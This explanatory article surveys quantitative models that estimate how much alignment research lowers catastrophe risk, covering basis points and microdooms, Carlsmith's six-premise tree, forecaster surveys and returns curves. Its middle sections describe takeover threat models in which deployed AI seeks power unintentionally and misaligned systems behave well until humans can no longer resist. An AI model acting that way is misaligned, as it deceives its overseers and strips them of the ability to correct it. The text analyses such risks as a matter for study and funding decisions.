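# Quantitative models that convert alignment research into reduced catastrophe risk

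## What these models estimate, and in what units

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their builders and users want. It includes methods for specifying a system's goal, for training the system to keep to that goal in situations its developers never tested, and for detecting when it pursues something else. AI safety research is the wider field, in which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes audits, benchmarks, secure infrastructure for evaluations and forecasts of downstream impact.

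The catastrophe these models consider is one where highly capable AI systems act on goals that nobody intended and humans lose the power to correct them, with extinction as the worst outcome. Dewey (2017) used the term "misalignment risk" in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* for the question of whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. He distinguished it from strategic risk, which comes from how influential actors react to the rise of advanced AI. Dewey was then the programme officer for AI risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, where he could fund alignment research.

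Since about 2015, a few researchers, forecasters and funders have tried to estimate how much alignment research lowers the probability of catastrophe. Their estimates appear more often in forum posts, spreadsheets and web calculators than in journals, and are usually hundredths of a percentage point or less.

Existential risk here means the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, however, that writers disagree about which events count as existential catastrophes. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, a forum post on what risk reduction is worth, deliberately uses a non-standard definition, based on the potential value of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than on the human species.

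Outside philosophy, the common term is p(doom), a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the figure at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes 10% and 20% as typical of the odds researchers debate, though some are far higher.

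The estimated risk reduction depends on which catastrophes are counted. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5%, and of any existential catastrophe from AI, including extinction, at 20%. A project that reduces the probability of every kind of existential catastrophe by a relative 1% lowers the first probability by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 0.2, so its reported effect is four times as large under the wider definition.

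### Why anyone wants a number

Funders and researchers have to decide how to divide their money and time among projects. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a field where limited funding and too few researchers made trade-offs inevitable. For an individual, the choice is often between careers. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* grew out of a choice between working on AI safety and founding a company to give the earnings away. It presents a calculator that reports the impact of a career in "GiveWell-equivalent dollars" (GiveWell evaluates charities, mostly in global health).

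It is possible to choose between projects without a numerical estimate. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned, describes project ideas by their theory of change, the organisations already working on them, and their pros and cons. This helps identify neglected work but provides no common scale for comparing a policy campaign with a technical project.

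Reductions in catastrophe risk can't be measured directly, because such a catastrophe happens once or not at all. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates the feasibility of methods for finding a cost-effectiveness threshold. The post calls randomised trials "impossible", Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors) "even more impossible", and natural experiments "unlikely". It rates estimating the reduction in risk directly as feasible "with effort", but its recommendation for that method is only "maybe".

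People build these models for different purposes. Dickens (2016) built the one in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* to decide where to donate, but he also hoped it would show people where they disagreed most. Holden Karnofsky, while at GiveWell, had warned against taking expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. A comment under *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* applies this warning to AI safety and adds that global health charities get much clearer and tighter feedback than AI safety organisations do. This seems right, since an error in an estimate for malaria nets can show up in mortality data within a few years, while an error in an alignment estimate may never show up. To avoid taking estimates literally, Dickens starts from a prior distribution over how good interventions tend to be and lets less reliable estimates shift it less.

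### Basis points, microdooms and other units

A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of absolute probability, or one chance in 10,000. A microdoom is one chance in a million of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms equal one basis point.

| Reduction in risk | As a chance | Basis points | Microdooms | Expected lives saved, if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
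| 1 percentage point | 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 80 million |
| 1 basis point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 800,000 |
| 1 microdoom | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 8,000 |

The last column counts only people now alive. It is an average over outcomes, because the project changes nothing in nearly every case and saves everyone in a very few. Some writers count years of life instead. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a median estimate of one million years of life saved per year of work. Using the post's figure of 40 remaining years per person, that is 25,000 lives, or about 3 microdooms by the table.

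All these units are absolute. A fall from 20% to 18% is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 10%, and the two are easy to confuse in speech. If two people agree that research cuts the risk by a tenth, but one starts at 20% and the other at 1%, the first would report a reduction of 200 basis points and the second 10.

The absolute reduction from a project also depends on unrelated risks. For example, a project might completely remove a 1% risk. If no other existential risk exists, the total falls from 1% to zero, a gain of 100 basis points. If other, independent risks already make catastrophe 99% likely, the total falls from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of one basis point. The chance of survival rises by the same proportion in both cases, about 1%, so a few people prefer to measure that, but the basis point is the usual unit. A figure in basis points is also incomplete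 without a time period, because a reduction in risk "this century" can be a mere delay if the same catastrophe arrives in the next one.

A marginal effect is the change in risk from one more researcher, project or dollar, rather than the average over all of them. Suppose that 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by 1 percentage point, and that 500 of them alone would have lowered it by 0.8 points. The average is 10 microdooms per researcher, but the additional 500 people added only 4 each. Someone deciding whether to join the field needs the marginal figure. A commenter under *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that its calculation did not give the marginal impact of a researcher. The author replied with a correction factor that makes each extra researcher contribute less than the one before. The user sets the rate of decline by judging what halving the alignment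 community would do.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the research, including others doing the same work later. If another group would have found the same method a year later, the project's effect is a one-year head start, which is valuable only if that year matters.

### The general identity

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* puts the quantity in its plainest form, as the probability of doom without a person's work minus the probability of doom with it. Nobody can observe either term, so most models break the difference into pieces that are easier to judge:

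Reduction in risk = baseline risk × share of that risk the work addresses × added chance that the work succeeds in time × adoption probability × effectiveness once adopted − harm done

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe without the project, given everything other people will do. The models include the share addressed because no project bears on every route to catastrophe. A reader commenting on the post on life-years asked whether most AI safety researchers actually work on product safety, which might have no bearing on existential risk. The share would be close to zero for that kind of work.

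The added chance of success is how much the project raises the probability that the problem is solved before someone deploys the dangerous system. If the project raises that probability from 30% to 38%, the right entry is 8 percentage points. Adoption probability is the chance that the relevant developers use the method once it exists. Effectiveness is the fraction of the addressed risk that the method removes when they use it. This can be below 100% because a method may work on most systems and fail on the one that matters.

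In an example with invented inputs, the baseline risk is 10% and the project addresses 20% of it, or 2 percentage points. The project raises the chance of a timely solution by 8 percentage points, which leaves 0.16 points. Developers adopt the result with probability 25%, which leaves 0.04 points, and adoption removes 25% of the addressed risk. The reduction is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 basis point (100 microdooms). Total risk falls from 10% to 9.99%, a relative reduction of 0.1%. Other plausible inputs would give a very different answer.

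The last step is to subtract the expected harm. If the same project had one chance in 1,000 of raising the risk by 5 percentage points, the expected harm would be half a basis point, which would cancel half of the benefit. Many calculators leave this term out. A commenter on *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, which accompanies a web calculator, asked its author to add the term so that users could get a result showing that they did more harm than good.

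Multiplying the factors is valid only if each is a probability given the ones before it, and multiplying separate averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the project adds 16% to the chance of success and developers adopt with probability 50%; in the other, both numbers are zero. The averages are 8% and 25%, as in the example, and their product is 2%. But the average of the products is 4%, which doubles the answer to 2 basis points. Correlation can also lower the answer, for instance if developers skip safety methods in the races where those methods matter most. The Fermi calculator has a related weakness, which its author concedes. It treats progress in AI and progress in safety as independent, although advanced AI could speed up safety work.

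### An early calculator

Dewey and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt published one of the first of these estimates, *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, on the Global Priorities Project website around 2015. It grew out of a conversation in which Dewey said he did not know how to calculate the chance that one more person entering the field would prevent a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt had a rough method, adapted from his earlier article on spreading risk reduction over time.

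The user first estimates the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI systems, taking into account all the safety work that people will do. The user then estimates what percentage of the bad scenarios a doubling of the safety community would avert, and how large that community will be when the risky systems arrive. The simplest calculation multiplies the risk by the percentage and divides by the number of people. With 10%, 10% and 1,000 people (again invented), the result is 10 microdooms per person. This figure is an average over the whole doubling, so if returns diminish, the first person to join averts somewhat more risk.

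The doubling question combines several terms from the identity above (the share addressed, the chance of success, adoption and effectiveness) into one judgement. Dewey found that easier than guessing the final answer. He expected the results to be correct only to within a few orders of magnitude, which is still enough to rule out some careers. He reasoned that fewer than 10 billion people are alive and that together they seem to have a large influence over the future. An estimate much lower than one in 10 billion therefore suggests that a person has better uses for their share of that influence.

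One commenter said his confusion had moved from the effect of a career to the total risk and the effect of a doubling, though he later called the framework a meaningful reduction. Another thought that present work would be the most valuable per person, so the community's eventual size was not very informative. He noted that adding people does not always speed up work. Dewey replied that the omission probably introduced an error of less than a factor of ten, since the community's eventual size tends to correlate with its size along the way. He also granted that the calculator ignored how early research can steer a field, and the difference between work that many people can do in parallel and work that has to happen in sequence. These are serious gaps in a tool meant to advise people on joining early.

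Cotton-Barratt also took on a larger version of the task, for which Kumar reports a recommended grant of $119,670. The abstract, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes a planned model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety. The model would include diminishing returns and uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive and what architecture it will use. In related work, his colleague Max Dalton modelled how money and people produce progress on a safety problem. The model fitted technical projects better than strategic ones, whose effects are harder to quantify. A funder who relied on such a model alone might favour technical work partly for that reason.

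### Families of model

Step-by-step chains estimate the factors of the identity, or some variant of them, and multiply them together. The posts on the impact of working on AI safety do this, using beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, how it would go by default, how long alignment takes, what part an organisation plays and how much one person helps it. Critics can dispute a single factor, but the modeller's errors also multiply.

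A researcher can ask people directly for the probability of catastrophe if some event happens, such as a solution to alignment by a given year, instead of estimating each step that links research to risk. The researcher then compares the answer with the same people's forecast without that condition. Respondents combine the steps in their heads, so the modeller does not have to write down a structure that may be wrong. But an outsider cannot see why two respondents differ, and the difference between the forecasts with and without the condition may not be an effect of the event.

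Willingness-to-pay models instead start with a price for a given reduction in risk and identify the projects that cost less. If a funder would pay $X to reduce risk by one basis point, then eliminating a danger that carries a risk of about 1 in 1,000 this century (10 basis points) is worth at most $10X. The post on trading dollars against risk uses climate change as its example. If realistic interventions cost far more than $10X, the author would not prioritise climate change for its direct effect on the long-run future, though there might be other reasons to work on it.

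## Risk trees: the baseline risk and where research acts on it

The general identity multiplies the baseline risk only by fractions, so the result cannot exceed the baseline. Modellers often estimate the baseline with a risk tree. They split the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, assign each step a probability given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

The method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study used fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on the best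 way to model AI risk, and they think this method fits AI poorly without a lot of adaptation because it assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Their paper is mostly about misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the problem seems at least as bad for misaligned AI.

Some risk trees contain no numbers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses only true-or-false variables, on the grounds that many of the parameters are too uncertain to quantify. Such a model can show where an intervention might act, but not how much risk it would remove.

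### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, assigns probabilities to a risk tree, and much later work starts from it. It concerns "APS" systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would let them do. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so extinction is not required.

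Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Both sets of estimates are now dated.

| Premise, by 2070 (each assumes the ones before it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
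|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
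| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith took the first number from his own forecast of AI progress. The second reflects his view that planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks people want done, though collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead. He was least sure how to think about the third. Training a system on its behaviour does not give developers direct control over its objectives, which makes alignment hard, but he thought selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot.

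On the fourth premise, he expected less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and put pressure on the rest, but also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first. He put the probability of the fifth below one half because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

He added that he would probably raise the total by a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he changed.

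The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment. Their total is lower because they expected fewer disasters and, above all, expected the world to recover from them. They gave the fifth premise 5%, compared with his 40%. Their answer on the sixth premise is also much lower, at 40% compared with his 95%, but Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, where he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Using his 95% would make their product 0.5%.

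Carlsmith did not move far towards their numbers because the written arguments had not persuaded him and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. Much of the apparent optimism in the 1% may therefore come from its earlier cutoff date.

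### The premises that research can change

Alignment research can do little about the first two premises, which depend on AI progress and on demand. The sixth is mostly a value judgement. Carlsmith mentions one possible exception, that the systems that took over might be partly aligned, which would make the future less bad.

The third premise is the most obvious target, and research can lower its probability in two ways. Research can make aligned systems easier to build, and it can improve tests, since a developer who can see that a system is misaligned will find it less attractive to deploy. The system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, so research on limiting its capabilities or its access to the outside world also helps.

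Research can lower the probability of the fourth premise by giving developers and regulators evidence that leads them to stop a dangerous deployment, or by catching failures while they are small. The fifth premise depends on whether humans can correct failures after they happen. Carlsmith thought humans might well contain a series of worsening incidents, but he listed several ways this could go wrong. Capabilities might advance too fast, safe systems might cost too much to compete, or misaligned systems might behave well until humans could no longer threaten them by resisting. Methods for detecting hidden misalignment after deployment are directly relevant to the last of these.

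Suppose a research programme lowers the probability of the third premise from 40% to 38%. The other five premises multiply to 12.8%, so the total risk falls by 12.8% of 2 percentage points, or 26 basis points, from 5.14% to 4.88%. The 2 points are an expected reduction that already accounts for the chance that the research fails or is not adopted. A 20% chance of lowering the premise by 10 points gives the same figure.

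| Premise lowered by 2 percentage points | Reduction with Carlsmith's numbers | Reduction with the superforecasters' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 26 basis points | 0.7 basis points |
| 4. Deployment and serious failure | 16 basis points | 1.7 basis points |
| 5. Failure to correct | 26 basis points | 8.4 basis points |

With the superforecasters' numbers, cutting one percentage point from the correction premise (5%) looks about twelve times as valuable as cutting one from the alignment premise (58%). This comparison is partly misleading, because lowering 5% to 3% removes two-fifths of the premise and is presumably much harder than lowering 58% to 56%. The tree doesn't show which premise is easiest to cut, but a relative 5% cut to any one of them lowers the total risk by a relative 5%, which is 26 basis points for Carlsmith and 1 for the superforecasters.

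The calculation also holds the probabilities of the other premises fixed, but research would probably change them. If research solves the easier versions of the alignment problem, the third premise remains true only in worlds where the problem is harder, and the later premises are more likely in those worlds. In that case 26 basis points is too high. But research that fails to make alignment easy in general might still produce some aligned systems that help defend against misaligned ones, which would lower the probability of the fifth premise as well.

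### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for his suspicion that long chains of this kind produce low answers whatever the truth is. Carlsmith accepted part of it. People find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises are true, so they may underestimate the probability of the later ones. They also hesitate to give any premise 99%, so each extra premise lowers the product. Six premises at 80% give 26%, and ten give 11%. The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

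He replied that a short argument can hide the same problem, since a single guess at the total may overlook several things that all have to go wrong. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced his report, he wrote that he did not see giving up decomposition as a solution. He also rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He didn't think this removed much of the bias, because he was already used to the six-premise version.

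The superforecasters' answers are some evidence for the objection, since their direct estimate of 1% is five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises. The comparison is rough, however, because multiplying medians need not reproduce what a typical forecaster believes.

A deeper objection concerns which outcome the tree treats as the default. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argued that Carlsmith had asked how to avoid catastrophe, when the goal is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares had a similar concern. If survival requires several things to go right, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of survival instead of the chance of catastrophe. Six requirements at 80% each then give a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe, though the estimate for each step looks just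 as modest.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which catastrophe occurs only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it might first seem, even for someone with no view either way.

### Larger networks: MTAIR

One response to these problems is to replace the single line of premises with a network. The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate. The map includes the routes to highly capable AI, how suddenly capabilities might jump, how trained systems might acquire goals of their own, and what different safety research agendas might achieve. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project extended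 an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and turned it into software that can take probability estimates. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to an earlier series of posts, lists the intended uses as exploration, planning and decision support.

The advantage of a network is that one uncertain quantity can affect several others. If capabilities jump suddenly, for example, developers have less time to test systems and governments have less time to respond, so the fourth and fifth premises both become more likely. With a tree, the person filling it in has to remember to adjust each number. Jackson and colleagues see the same advantage in Bayesian networks, which store a probability for each variable given the variables that influence it. They warn that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for these networks, and the number of inputs grows quickly.

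*A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's tree, built by members of the project. One expert may give an event a 15% probability where another gives it 80%, so the model includes a distribution over expert opinion as well as the probability of the event itself. It also treats rival models as competing experts, which a user can weight differently. To support this approach, the paper cites a long dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a shared model led 20 of 22 organisations to back the same plan. It's not obvious that this carries over to AI, which is harder to inspect than an oil platform.

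A later workshop on the model criticised Carlsmith's premises. Participants thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an odd intermediate stage for a takeover through persuasion and legal purchases. They also thought that the third premise merges very different worlds, including some where careful developers have aligned systems and reckless competitors do not. Several wanted to split it into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. The split matters for valuing research, which might make aligned systems easier to build without changing the chance that someone builds a misaligned one. Participants agreed that the tree leans towards optimism, but did not think the answer was to reverse it so that survival needs everything to go right.

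### "Dissolving" the risk

All of these totals come from best guesses. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, Bates asked what happens when those guesses are very uncertain. The essay borrows a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why humans see no alien civilisations. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about the steps of a modified Carlsmith tree, leaving out the date and the chance that AGI is never invented. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by computer, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step.

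Without this treatment, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. Slightly more than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. So many were low because a single low answer can make the whole product small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and no later step can raise that, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Bates gave 1.6% as the best single estimate and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

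The skew is real, but 1.6% is a poor baseline for valuing research because Bates got it from the geometric mean of the odds, which gives little weight to a small number of very high risks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 7.8%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%. A project that cuts the risk by a relative 1% in either case lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7.8 basis points, and about three-quarters of that reduction comes from the unlikely high-risk case. A commenter under *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, defended the geometric mean as a good default for combining equally informed people's forecasts, but noted exceptions and reported that Ord had objected.

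The method also treats the steps as independent, because it mixes answers from different people. If those who expect alignment to be hard also expect containment to fail, the mixing removes that correlation. Bates conceded that the method fails when answers are correlated. Respondents' direct estimates roughly matched the products of the probabilities they gave for each step, which is some evidence against the multiple-stage objection.

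The point about where research is most useful still holds. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and identified containment as the most informative step to study. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failing to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two.

### Published baselines and the cap they set

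Surveys of forecasters give baseline risks without a risk tree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, paid participants to make forecasts and to persuade one another. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, which the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. Few participants changed their minds.

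Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out. How the question was asked may matter even more. When the researchers asked the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this.

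The Forecasting Research Institute's newer figures depend on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

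People who work on existential risk give higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field and in AI safety asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Critics pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people from one school of thought, and people who doubt the risk rarely become leaders in reducing it.

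The same respondents gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate over 90% of jobs. Anyone who accepts that forecast would put Carlsmith's first premise close to 100%, which alone would raise his original total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

| Forecaster and event | By | Baseline | Value of a relative cut of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022: extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.38 basis points |
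| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2023: existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 1% | 1 basis point |
| Carlsmith, 2021: the same event | 2070 | 5% | 5 basis points |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress: AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | 2 basis points |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress: the same event | 2100 | 10% | 10 basis points |
| Summit attendees, 2026: extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 25 basis points |

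The rows describe different events, so the differences between them only partly reflect disagreement. But a modeller has to choose one, and that choice alone can change the estimated value of a piece of research by a factor of more than 60.

The baseline also caps how much risk research can remove. Someone who accepts a baseline of 0.38% can't claim that a research programme will remove 50 basis points, because there are only 38 to remove. For alignment research the cap is well below the summit's 25%, because that figure includes other dangers, such as a pandemic or a group using obedient AI to seize power.

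The cap applies only to additional research. Forecasters presumably assume that safety work will continue, so their estimates already include its expected benefit. If all safety work stopped, the risk could rise well above the forecast, so the field's total contribution could be larger than the baseline risk.

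## From research effort to a solved problem: difficulty and diminishing returns

A risk tree estimates the value of solving alignment, but not how much one more researcher would help solve it. To estimate that, modellers need a returns curve, which gives the reduction in risk for each level of total research effort. Nobody can fit this curve to data because alignment hasn't been solved yet, so modellers choose its shape, usually based on an assumption about how hard the problem is.

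### Logarithmic returns from unknown difficulty

The usual argument comes from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 and 2015 series of posts. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D and is solved completely once total effort reaches D, with no partial solution before then. A potential funder doesn't know D, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

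On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, such beliefs form a wide, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that the problem could plausibly take. This is a log-uniform distribution, in which D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. The chance that z units of effort are enough is the share of the box to the left of z:

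P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is the slope of this function:

P(next unit solves it) = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Since x and y are constants, the chance is proportional to 1 divided by the effort already spent.

In an invented example, someone might think alignment takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, so that ln(y/x) is 9.2. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5. Another 100 researcher-years add about 1 point when the total is 1,000, but only about 0.11 when it is 10,000.

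These are the chances before any work starts. If the field has already spent z without success, D must be greater than z. That rules out difficulties up to z and spreads their probability over the rest of the range, so the next unit's chance of success rises to 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). In the example, the next 100 researcher-years after an unsuccessful 10,000 have a 0.22% chance of success instead of 0.11%. Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution, which suits someone with no idea even of the scale of the difficulty. The chance is then α/z, which again includes the factor 1/z, and α describes how quickly the probability of very high difficulties falls off.

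Cotton-Barratt (2014), *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses the same approach to derive a formula for the benefit per dollar of research. The formula resembles the three-factor model that GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. The 1/z term corresponds to neglectedness, and the width of the box corresponds to tractability, since a narrower box makes each doubling of effort more likely to succeed.

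Cotton-Barratt lists cases where a flat distribution over difficulty is wrong. A problem may combine a part of unknown difficulty with routine work of known size, say 1,000 units. No effort below 1,000 units can then succeed, and the probability may be concentrated just above that point. Alignment seems likely to be such a problem, because even a correct idea would need a lot of testing on real systems. A problem may also have a slow but certain solution that takes a known amount of work, which puts a spike in the distribution at that amount.

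The problem may also be impossible. Someone who gives that a 30% chance should multiply every probability above by 0.7 at the start. If the field then covers half of the box without success, that chance rises to 46%. In practice, though, failure is hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who brainstorms approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is, so a failure may mean either a bad idea or a hard problem.

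### From one problem to a whole field

Alignment may be many problems instead of one. For that case, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. Each order of magnitude then contains about the same number of problems and yields about the same total benefit, but takes ten times as much work as the one before. If people solve the easiest problems first, returns are again logarithmic. Actual progress should follow this curve, whereas with a single problem only expected progress does.

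The order in which people choose problems matters little. Taking the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost first gives roughly the same shape, and working on everything in parallel gives a somewhat slower decline. In one of his toy fields, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

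Some historical evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. If they are, and resources grow exponentially, progress should be linear over time. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown about linearly despite exponentially growing resources, though he grants that running out of easy targets may not fully explain this. Nicholas Rescher had reached the same logarithmic law in 1978 from counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. But Roland Wagner-Döbler compared first-rate contributors with all contributors and found a logarithmic relationship only in mature fields. In young fields he found a square-root law, under which marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of effort. Alignment is a young field, so the square root may be the better guess, though a count of leading contributors is a doubtful measure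 of progress.

Cotton-Barratt's argument also assumes that no single discovery matters far more than the next biggest. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers lines of inquiry whose promise varies over many orders of magnitude. In that case progress has an upper limit, so returns are worse than logarithmic, although they look logarithmic over a wide range of effort. The post adds that models where people pursue the easiest gains first largely assume their conclusion. That criticism applies to some extent to every curve in this literature.

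### Three microdoom models from 2023

The forum post on microdooms used three simple models to estimate the value of one more career in AI safety. It assumed an existential risk from AI above 20% and a current workforce of 350, and it called the models extremely naive.

Its logarithmic model supposes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The gain from the 351st person is

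20% × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.005 percentage points,

or about 49 microdooms. The linear model supposes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points. That is 10 points divided among 9,650 people, or about 10 microdooms each.

The Pareto model describes differences between people. It assumes that the current 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points in total and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, which is 10 points divided by 350. The median is 31 and the 90th percentile is 269, so at least nine people in ten do less than the mean. (An exact Pareto distribution with that split would have a median of about 25, so the published percentiles come from a heavier tail.) The ideal size of the workforce doesn't affect these results, which one reader thought couldn't be right. It has no effect because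 the model has no returns curve and only divides up a total that the user supplies.

The estimates of 49 and 286 microdooms differ mostly because the first is the effect of adding one more person and the second is an average. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is almost the same as the Pareto model's mean of 286. The next person lowers it by 49, about a sixth as much, because returns have diminished.

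The logarithmic model also depends on where the curve starts. The post measured the 20 points from the first researcher, so about half of them had already been gained by the time the field reached 350 people. If all 20 points are still to be gained by growing from 350 people to 100,000, the divisor becomes ln(100,000/350) and the 351st person adds 101 microdooms.

### How many people already work on it

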